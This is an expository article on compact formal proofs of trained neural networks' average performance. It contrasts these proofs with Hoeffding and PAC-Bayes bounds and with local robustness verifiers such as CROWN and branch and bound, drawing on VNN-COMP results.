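# Compact proofs of neural network performance: global bounds, and the limits of writing the proofs by hand

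## Trained networks, proofs and guarantees of performance

A compact proof is a formal proof that a particular trained neural network achieves at least a given average performance over a whole distribution of inputs, where checking the proof takes much less computation than running the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out the approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tried it on very small networks. Their idea was to use knowledge of how a network arrives at its answers to shorten the proof. Most of what developers know about a network's reliability comes from running it on some examples and counting the right answers, whereas a proof also covers the examples they didn't run.

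### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula, and training adjusts its constants, called weights. Each layer of the formula multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and passes the result on. A stack of pure multiplications would collapse into a single one, so most networks put a nonlinear step between them, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network that reads sequences receives its input as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Transformers, which include current language models, move information between tokens by attention. The network scores each token it can access, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. It then outputs logits, one number per vocabulary entry, and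 the entry with the largest logit is the answer. Gross's February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives an example from a transformer that learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On the input 40, 62, 3, 0, its attention favours the larger numbers, and the logits are 16.8 for 61, 32.6 for 62 and 0.6 for 63, so it correctly answers 62.

That network has one attention layer, no ReLU, and 8,320 weights. Most of the early work on compact proofs concerns networks of about this size.

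### The claim to prove

Gross and colleagues aim at theorems of one form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(t))\,] \;\ge\; b$$

Here $M$ is the network with its weights frozen, $t$ is an input and $l$ is the correct answer to it. $D$ is a probability distribution over such pairs, which determines which inputs occur and how often. The function $f$ scores the network's output against the correct answer, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average score weighted by probability under $D$, and $b$ is the number that the proof certifies. If $f$ returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left-hand side is the network's accuracy. We call $b$ a global performance bound because it covers all of $D$, whereas the better-known robustness verifiers check the neighborhood of one input at a time.

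In the four-number task, there are $64^4$, or 16,777,216, equally likely sequences. A proof with $b = 0.95$ would establish that the network gets at least 15.9 million of these right, without identifying the ones it gets wrong. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on the task and found an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. This figure is exact because the task is small enough to run a network on every sequence, which takes a minute or a minute and a half, Gross said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025). A fifth number in the input would multiply the count by 64, to more than a billion. The length of the proof matters because running every input is infeasible for a language model that reads thousands of tokens.

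The template leaves both $f$ and $D$ open. The first paper uses accuracy for $f$ and makes all inputs equally likely under $D$, but a developer who worries far more about one kind of error than others can choose an $f$ that penalizes it heavily. $D$ can be harder to specify. It takes one line to define for the four-number task, but nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions people will ask a chatbot, so a proof about a chatbot would need a substitute, perhaps a large fixed collection of texts.

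### Three results that go by the name of guarantee

A test score with an error margin, a statistical bound on what training produces, and a proof about fixed weights rest on different evidence, even though all three can be reported as "accuracy is at least 95 percent."

| | Test score with a margin | PAC-Bayes bound | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | one fixed network | an average over networks near the trained one | one fixed network |
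| What it needs | fresh independent draws from $D$ | training data drawn from $D$, and a prior chosen in advance | the weights, and $D$ in mathematical form |
| Chance that the bound is false | small and known, say 5% | small and known, say 5% | none, if the proof is correct |
| Main weakness | blind to rare failures | often too loose to be of use | long, or loose, or both |

The test score is the cheapest of these. Draw $n$ inputs independently from $D$, run the network on them and count. If $a$ is the true accuracy and $\hat a$ the observed one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap between them:

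$$\Pr\left(|\hat a - a| \ge \varepsilon\right) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. For 10,000 samples that is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95 percent confidence. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) uses the same inequality to lower-bound the accuracy of its networks.

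The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so 10,000 runs give the same margin for a toy model with 8,320 weights as for the largest language model. No known method of proof comes close to matching this. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples, and a margin of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.8 million. Many published results don't state a margin. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, a two-point gap between two models on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise.

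Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a network goes badly wrong on one input in a million. A sample of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of containing such an input, and a tester needs about 3 million samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If a sample of 10,000 contains no failures, an exact calculation puts the failure rate below 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence, but this bound is still three hundred times the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of only 1.2 percent. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that the inequality is extremely loose when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

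How much this matters depends on how often people use the system. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At one billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about a thousand times daily. They estimate the probability that each test query elicits the bad behaviour, then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. The forecasts are useful and take far less work than a proof, but with this error rate they are not guarantees. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failures with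 probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, where plain sampling is computationally infeasible.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the network to be fixed before the sample is drawn, a condition that is easy to break. If the same data went into training, the margin no longer follows automatically, as *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough of the candidates are poor archers, the winner was probably just lucky. The correction is mild for a short list of candidates. Choosing the best of 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 samples widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 points, because the inequality now has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Training, however, chooses among all possible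 settings of the weights, which are too numerous for this correction to give a useful bound.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a distance. Before looking at the data, the analyst picks a prior $P$, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training leads to a posterior $Q$, a second distribution, usually concentrated around the trained weights. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the bound to the rate at which a language model makes things up. Apart from a small term that grows with the logarithm of $n$, it has this shape: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

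$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim Q}[R(M)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim Q}[\hat R(M)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R$ is the error rate over $D$, $\hat R$ is the error rate on the training examples, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$.

The divergence is usually what makes the bound too loose. With 10,000 examples, keeping the square root below ten percentage points requires a divergence of less than 200 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). For the four-number network, which has 8,320 weights, that is about a fortieth of a nat per weight. More data allows a larger divergence, but language models have billions of weights, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that the standard bounds for them are often vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, such as a bound that the error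 rate is at most 100 percent. Better priors help, and so do sharper inequalities of the kind used in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' output. Even a tight PAC-Bayes bound is a statistical statement about what a training procedure tends to produce, whereas Gross and colleagues want a statement about one set of weights that already exists.

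A proof has no failure probability $\delta$. If the reasoning and the computation are both correct, the bound holds, and it accounts for unusual inputs that no tester would have thought to try, whether or not the network saw them during training.

Proofs share some of the problems of testing. If users behave differently from $D$, the theorem is still true but, like a test score, no longer relevant. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, also suggested to Gross that an average is a strange thing to certify for someone who worries about rare disasters. Gross replied that these proofs split the inputs into cases, bound the worst result within each case and then combine the cases by weight, so one can give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the proof strategy. He added that doing so might make the bounds much worse.

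To exclude a one-in-a-million failure, the certified lower bound $b$ on average accuracy would have to exceed 0.999999. In the first paper, the tightest proof that avoided running every input certified about 95 percent on average, which leaves room for one failure in twenty. For these networks, 10,000 random samples determine the accuracy more closely than the short proofs do, with a 5 percent risk of error. The case for compact proofs therefore can't rest on the bounds certified so far, and much of it now rests on what a person needs to know about a network to write a short proof at all.

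### Joining proof to interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm the network carries out. Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, has compared it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which contains all the instructions but not in a form meant for people to read. The algorithm in the four-number networks is to attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever gets the attention. Researchers usually test such an account by overwriting the parts of the network that it treats as unimportant and checking whether the network still performs well. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's place in the sequence, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent, so that part evidently wasn't helping. A proof has to meet a stricter standard, because it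 must allow for the worst that the unexplained parts could do.

The idea of combining the two fields predates the first compact proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that powerful AI systems should come with proofs that they meet human requirements, and expected mechanistic interpretability and automated theorem proving to make this feasible. Gross and colleagues applied the combination to actual trained weights. Gross came from software verification. During his doctorate he was on the team that verified encryption code for the HTTPS protocol, and he helps develop Coq, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof). Judging by his February 2024 talk, he became interested in interpretability through Neel Nanda's write-up of a network that had learned modular arithmetic.

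The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the project. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, provided the initial support and advised the team. The paper came out in June 2024 and later appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference.

The project's purpose had changed by then. Gross told AXRP in March 2025 that it began as an effort to get proofs about neural networks and became a way to measure how well someone understands a network, largely because the proofs were so hard to get. He thinks such a measure would be useful if AI systems start to do the interpreting. OpenAI had already used one language model to label the neurons of another, and it is difficult to tell how far to trust such labels, whereas anyone can check a proof and see how short it is and how good a bound it gives.

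ARC funded the work but did not share the original hope. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post released with the paper, ARC called provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal and valued the project as a starting point for alternatives. Nine months later, Gross said he had not yet run into anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling the proofs up.

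## Local robustness verification and why it does not give a global bound

Researchers were proving theorems about individual trained networks years before the first compact proof. Most of that work concerns local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of one given input. Researchers study it because of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such alteration of a particular input exists. Verifiers now handle networks hundreds of times larger than the four-number transformer, but their results cannot be added up into a global performance bound.

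### One input and the ball around it

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define the property as follows. Let $N$ be a classifier, $x_0$ an input, and $i_0$ the label that $N$ gives to $x_0$. Then $N$ is locally robust at $x_0$ with radius $\epsilon$ if

$$\min_{i \neq i_0}\big(N(x)_{i_0} - N(x)_i\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

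where $N(x)_i$ is the network's score for label $i$. The norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so the "ball" is really a box in which every pixel can move up or down by $\epsilon$ independently of the others. A common radius for small photographs is 2/255, or two brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The correct label doesn't appear in the definition. A network can be perfectly robust around a picture that it gets wrong.

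The left-hand side, $f(x)$, is the margin by which the network's answer wins, and $f^\star$ is its smallest value in the ball. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) treats verification as the search for $f^\star$. The margin at any one input in the ball is an upper bound on $f^\star$, so a single input with a negative margin proves that the network is not robust in the ball. A proof of robustness needs a lower bound, which has to hold for infinitely many inputs. Attack programs such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that shrinks the margin, give only upper bounds. An input with a negative margin may therefore exist even if PGD doesn't find one.

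### Exact search

A ReLU is in one of two phases, either passing its input through or outputting zero. Once a solver fixes the phase of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear formula, and finding its minimum over a box is easy. Many ReLUs keep the same phase throughout the ball, so the solver doesn't have to choose a phase for them. ReLUs whose input can be negative or positive are called unstable, and $K$ unstable ReLUs have up to $2^K$ combinations of phases.

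Mixed-integer solvers turn each combination into a setting of 0-or-1 variables. Suppose the number $z$ entering a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The solver introduces a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1 and places four constraints on the ReLU's output $h$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver then minimizes the margin over the inputs and all the $a$'s together, discarding groups of combinations when it can show that none of them contains the minimum. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead treat the phases as true-or-false statements. When some set of phases leads to a contradiction, the solver records that set and skips any later combination that includes it. Both methods give the exact answer if they finish.

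These verifiers may not finish. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one, or rules one out, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built from 3-SAT, the textbook example of an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of $c$ conditions on $v$ true-or-false variables, each involving three of the variables, and the problem is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. The formula becomes a network with $v$ inputs between 0 and 1, one layer of $c + 2v$ ReLUs, and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if the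 inputs meet every condition, and the second is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input brings the first output to 1 and the second to 0 would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This describes the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than an encoded logic puzzle. But when Li and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, many runs hit the 2,500-second limit. Even with fewer than about 180 of the 0-or-1 variables, solving time ranged from milliseconds to beyond that limit.

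### Interval propagation

The alternative is a relaxation, which replaces an exact computation with a faster one whose bound may be looser but is still valid. The simplest is interval propagation, which starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower end of the range uses the lower end of each number with a positive weight and the upper end of each number with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the range $[l, u]$ into $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network a few times, however many inputs the starting ranges contain.

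A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong. Let $x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$ and let the network output

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$$

The output is always 0, but interval propagation gives each ReLU the range $[0, 1]$ and subtracts one range from the other to get $[0-1,\; 1-0] = [-1, 1]$. To reach the upper end, the first ReLU would have to output 1 while the second outputs 0, which is impossible because they have the same input. A range shows how large or small a number can be, but not how it varies with other numbers. In a real network, thousands of numbers depend on the same pixels, so most of the extreme combinations that the intervals allow are impossible.

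Cutting the input range in two only partly fixes this. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$ both ReLUs output 0 and the bound is exact, but for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ both still have the range $[0, 1]$, so the bound on $y$ is no better than before. Smaller pieces help, because a piece of width $w$ bounds $y$ within $\pm w$. That works for one input coordinate, but a photograph has thousands of coordinates to cut.

### Linear relaxation

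The CROWN family of methods keeps track of the dependence on the input by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, set out the steps. For an unstable ReLU with input $z$ in $[l, u]$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backward, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines according to the sign of its coefficient, until only the input variables remain. This gives a linear formula that lies below (or above) the output everywhere in the box, and its minimum (or maximum) is at a corner. The lines depend on the ranges $[l, u]$, so the program first gets rough ranges from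 interval propagation and then tightens them with backward passes from the intermediate layers.

In the example $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. To bound $y$ from below, take the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second:

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; -\tfrac12 - \left|\alpha - \tfrac12\right|$$

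With a slope of 0 or 1 this gives $-1$, the same as interval propagation. With $\alpha = 1/2$ it gives $-1/2$, and by symmetry the upper bound is $1/2$. Standard CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule. A refinement called $\alpha$-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient descent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can make the bound looser but not invalid.

Even the best slope leaves half of the error when the two terms come from separate neurons, because CROWN bounds each neuron separately. If the network instead computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ once and uses the result twice, CROWN eliminates the error. Its backward pass adds the neuron's coefficients, $1 - 1 = 0$, before bounding the neuron with lines, so it returns exactly 0. Interval propagation returns $[-1, 1]$ in both cases.

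### Branch and bound

Case splitting makes the bound exact for separate neurons, provided that the bounding method keeps linear formulas. Splitting on the phase of the first ReLU gives two cases. If $x \ge 0$, both ReLUs pass their input through and $y = x - x = 0$. If $x \le 0$, both output zero, so $y = 0$.

Branch and bound does this systematically. In the version Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier computes a relaxed lower bound on the margin for the whole ball and stops if it is positive. Otherwise it chooses an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase. It bounds both, splits again wherever the bound is still negative, and declares the network robust once every remaining case has a positive bound. If a case still has a negative bound after the phases of all the ReLUs are fixed, the property is false. The relaxation lets the verifier avoid exploring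 most of the tree, but in the worst case the tree has $2^K$ leaves, as in exact search.

Much recent work speeds up the search of this tree. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound nearly always rises with each further split along a path, so their verifier, BMiner, makes several splits at once and then searches backward for the point where the bound turned positive. This cut the average running time by 17 to 30 percent on 500 problems from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), but it doesn't change how the problem grows.

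E-Globe, the verifier of Li and colleagues, focuses on tightening the upper bound on the smallest margin, $f^\star$. It writes the input to each ReLU as $z = p - q$, with $p, q \ge 0$ and $pq = 0$, which makes $p$ the ReLU's output. A nonlinear optimizer then searches for the network input with the smallest margin. It may find only a local minimum, but that is still the margin of a real input, so it is a valid upper bound on $f^\star$. CROWN-type relaxation supplies the lower bound, and branch and bound narrows the gap. On ten MNIST images with a radius of 0.1, the upper bounds were on average 0.43 above the true minimum, while the lower bounds from $\alpha$-CROWN were 35.5 below it. This comparison overstates E-Globe's advantage, because only a lower bound can certify a network. For the full system, Li and colleagues report a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude over mixed-integer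 solvers, depending on how large a final gap the user accepts.

The full title of the E-Globe paper includes the phrase "$\epsilon$-global verification," which readers who come from compact proofs can easily misread. "Global" there refers to the global minimum of the margin inside one ball, as opposed to a local minimum where an optimizer gets stuck, and $\epsilon$ is the gap between the two bounds. LeCates and Wu use "global" for a bound on the whole network rather than on one layer. Neither sense means that the bound covers a distribution of inputs.

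### What the tools could do in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks seven tools, with $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026 the field grew to thirteen tools, and $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

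Selected 2026 benchmarks from Ladner and colleagues illustrate the scale. Where the report states no time limit per problem, the time is the benchmark's total budget divided by its number of problems.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | about 90 s |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
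| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | about 20 min |

The largest of these networks has more than 16,000 times as many parameters as the four-number transformer, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller. Even so, making them verifiable meant using only two or three layers and replacing one standard component, and they classify only about 60 percent of images correctly.

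One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much branch and bound contributes, because it works without it. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then $\alpha$-CROWN, and gives up if those fail. It proved 544 properties, while the winner proved 1,982, though part of the difference comes from benchmarks SuperSimple didn't support. Faster bounding also helps, since branch and bound repeats that step thousands of times. Luna, by LeCates and Wu, is a C++ implementation of $\alpha$-CROWN. On CPUs with a 300-second limit, it finished 1,974 of 2,004 problems from the 2025 competition, while the standard Python implementation finished 1,887. On GPUs both finished every problem, and Luna was about two to three times faster. These counts include runs that ended with the verdict "unknown."

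How far these results count as proofs depends on the software. Luna, like other leading verifiers, calculates with rounded numbers, so LeCates and Wu claim that it is sound (never certifies a false claim) only up to rounding error. Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and found 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN. The organizers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

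### Why the balls don't add up

Researchers usually summarize local results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness at a given radius. Ladner and colleagues report it for six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. One CIFAR-10 network classifies 83.54 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent at radius 2/255. The second figure covers only those test images and small changes to them, so it isn't a proved lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs.

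How much local proofs around test points contribute to a global bound depends on the probability that a new input from $D$ lands in one of the verified balls. If that probability were 90 percent, local proofs would give an excellent global bound. For photographs it is practically zero, because two pictures hardly ever agree to within two brightness steps in every coordinate unless one is a copy of the other. The usual objection is that the balls cover almost none of the input space. This is true, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates and a ball of radius 2/255 spans at most 4/255 of the range of each, so ten thousand such balls fill less than one part in $10^{5{,}500}$ of the space of possible images. But small volume alone doesn't rule out a good global bound, because nearly all of that space looks like static, which no camera produces, and an average over $D$ gives such inputs almost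 no weight.

The argument that there are too many boxes to check fails when a network has only a few inputs. Boxes with sides of 4/255 divide the unit square into about 4,100 pieces, which a verifier could check in an afternoon if each took a few seconds. Five dimensions would take more than a billion boxes of that size, but the boxes can be larger. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and their properties concern large regions of possible flight situations rather than small balls around recorded ones.

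Using larger boxes does not solve the problem for images, because the bounds loosen faster than the boxes grow. In the MNIST experiments of Li and colleagues, increasing the radius tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, increased the average error of $\alpha$-CROWN from 0.47 to 35.5, a factor of 76. The error grows because more ReLUs become unstable and the lines fit each of them less closely. A large enough box also contains inputs with different correct answers, so a good network should violate the property that its answer never changes within the box.

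The proofs behind certified accuracy also cover only the test points, but Hoeffding's inequality extends the count to $D$, as it does for any test score. If the 10,000 images are a fresh random sample from $D$, the share of all images on which the network is both correct and provably robust is within about 1.4 points of 66.04 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Plain testing can't establish this about robustness, but the result is still a test score with a margin of error, not a proof. As a lower bound on ordinary accuracy, it is weaker than counting correct answers, which gives 83.54 percent with the same margin and takes 10,000 runs of the network.

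Certified accuracy is a global performance bound, with no statistical qualification, for some distributions $D$. Suppose each input is a randomly chosen one of the 10,000 test images, with every pixel changed by up to two brightness steps in any way, random or malicious, and the original label still counts as correct. The network's accuracy on $D$ is then at least 66.04 percent. Each image has about $10^{2{,}100}$ variants even if pixels change only in whole steps, so running the network on all of them is infeasible, and the verifier's proof is vastly shorter than a brute-force one. It therefore meets the letter of the definition of a compact proof. But $D$ contains only slightly altered copies of images whose labels people already know, and users will mostly give the network other inputs.

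The ball is hard to define for networks that take tokens as input, because tokens are separate symbols with nothing in between. The four-number task does have an obvious notion of distance, but changing 62 to 63 in the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0 changes the correct answer, so a network that is always right can't be locally robust there. For photographs, the ball substitutes for a definition of the right answer, since nobody can write down what makes a picture show a cat, but everyone agrees that a tiny change in brightness leaves it a cat. The four-number task has an exact definition of the right answer, so it doesn't need a substitute.

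Researchers have found ways to build neighborhoods for text. The safeNLP benchmark starts with questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and adds variants with altered characters, altered words and whole paraphrases. A language model turns each variant into a list of numbers, and the region to verify is the smallest box containing those lists. A proof that a classifier gives the right label throughout the box covers every generated variant. The box probably also contains an enormous number of points that correspond to no sentence, and a new paraphrase can easily fall outside it. The proof applies only to the small classifier, not to the language model that produces its inputs. Local verification is therefore possible for tokenized text, but someone has to choose the neighborhoods, and the value of the proof depends on that choice.

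The verifier must also be run separately for every point. Certified accuracies for that benchmark's six image classifiers required 60,000 runs of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, each limited to 1,000 seconds. Of these, 2,994 timed out, using roughly 35 days of machine time without a verdict. For one of the networks, 14 percent of the test images remained undecided. Checking a few thousand points is feasible and is enough for a statistical estimate. Covering a distribution by proof takes far more computation, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can vary, and the work on one ball does little to shorten the work on the next.

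Gross and colleagues also distinguish their approach from local verification by observing that verifiers tend to derive their proof strategies from the network's architecture alone. The bounds depend on the weights, but verifiers apply the same procedure to every network of a given kind. $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, for example, does not use the knowledge that a network attends to larger numbers and copies them.

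### Guarantees between local and global

Some verified properties already cover every possible input. The cersyve benchmark, for example, consists of networks that act as safety certificates for control systems. Each network marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier must show, for the whole bounded state space, that every marked state obeys the safety constraints and that the controller never steers the system out of the marked set. This is a stronger kind of claim than one about an average, because a property that holds for every input holds with probability 1 under any $D$ on that space.

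The drawback is that the claim is all or nothing. Suppose a network that should output the largest of four numbers makes some mistakes. A verifier checking whether the network is always right would reject the claim, return one sequence that the network gets wrong, and stop, so the developer would not learn whether there are ten more such sequences or ten million. Claims about every input suit controllers with a handful of inputs and a precise safety condition, but not the many networks that are very good without being perfect, which is most of them.

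Global robustness extends the local property to the whole input space by requiring that any two inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of each other get the same answer. No useful classifier can satisfy this literally, because any sequence of steps shorter than $\epsilon$ from an input with one answer to an input with another must contain two consecutive inputs with different answers. Practical versions therefore exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence, or require only that its scores change by less than some limit. Checking them means reasoning about two copies of the network at once, which can square the number of phase combinations. The competition's property language had no direct way to express a claim about two runs of one network until 2026. Some benchmarks contain related claims, such as that a network which estimates the size of a database query's result gives a larger estimate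 for a larger input. Global robustness requires consistency but not correctness, so a network that gives every input the same answer satisfies it.

The term causes some confusion, because Gross and colleagues also use "global robustness" in their introduction, although their theorems bound average performance.

A Lipschitz bound makes it unnecessary to run a separate verification for each new input. It is a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $r$ never changes the margin by more than $Lr$. Once $L is known, running the network once is enough to certify a new input, since a margin greater than $L\epsilon$ guarantees robustness at radius $\epsilon$. The easiest way to get $L$ is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances and multiply these factors. ReLU never stretches distances. In the earlier example, the first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x, x)$,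 which stretches distances by $\sqrt2$, and the final subtraction can stretch them by $\sqrt2$ again. The product is 2, while the true value is 0, because the first layer doesn't produce the directions that the subtraction stretches. Each additional layer multiplies in another such overestimate, and worst-case errors grow similarly in compact proofs. Tighter methods exist but take more computation. However tight $L$ is, it extends a known answer only to nearby inputs, so a global accuracy bound would still need known answers near almost everything that $D$ can produce.

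Some verification tools handle larger networks by using statistical methods instead of proof. NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, have a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates its error margins on sampled data. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's mode gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Quantitative verification comes closest to what a compact proof delivers. It determines how many inputs violate a property, or what share of the probability they carry, rather than only whether any do. Branch and bound adapts to this easily. It totals the probability of the regions where the property provably holds and, separately, of those where it provably fails, and leaves the rest undecided. Take $x$ uniformly distributed on $[-1, 1]$ and the property $\mathrm{relu}(x) > 1/4$. The property fails on $[-1, 0]$, which has probability 1/2, and holds on $[1/2,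 1]$, which has probability 1/4. Interval propagation is inconclusive on $[0, 1/2]$, which has the remaining 1/4. The property therefore holds with probability between 1/4 and 1/2. Splitting the undecided region at 1/4 gives the exact value, 3/8.

If the property is "the network's answer is correct" and the probability is taken under $D$, the first total is a global performance bound in the form that Gross and colleagues use. The bound is sound at every stage, and stopping early only makes it looser. Counting the inputs that violate a property is at least as hard as deciding whether any do, since anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero. The computation the method needs depends on the number of regions, and a generic verifier finds these by halving input ranges or fixing one ReLU at a time, without using any knowledge of how the network works. In a compact proof, a person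 who understands the network's algorithm chooses the cases, and can put thousands of inputs into one case because the network treats them alike.

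## What a compact proof is and how it is measured

A compact proof consists of a program and an argument about that program. The program, $C$, reads the weights of a network and returns a number. The argument, $Q$, shows that this number never exceeds the network's true performance, whatever weights $C$ reads:

$$C(M') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M'(t))\,] \quad \text{for every network } M' \text{ of the given kind}$$

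Running $C$ on the trained network $M$ gives the bound $b = C(M)$. The whole proof consists of $Q$ and the trace of that run, which records every arithmetic step so that a checker can confirm that $C(M)$ equals $b$.

Because $Q$ covers all possible weights, researchers can write it once and reuse it. Gross and colleagues ran the same programs on all 151 of their networks. $Q$ also doesn't depend on researchers understanding the network correctly. They use their understanding to design $C$, and if that understanding is wrong, $C$ returns a bound that is low but still valid.

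Brute force has this form too. In the lecture slides *Compact Proofs*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write $C$ in a few lines of code that run the network on every possible sequence and return the fraction it answers correctly. For one network, the result is 0.9973. $Q$ is so simple here that they leave it as an exercise. In a shorter proof, $C$ does less, so $Q$ has to justify everything that $C$ skips.

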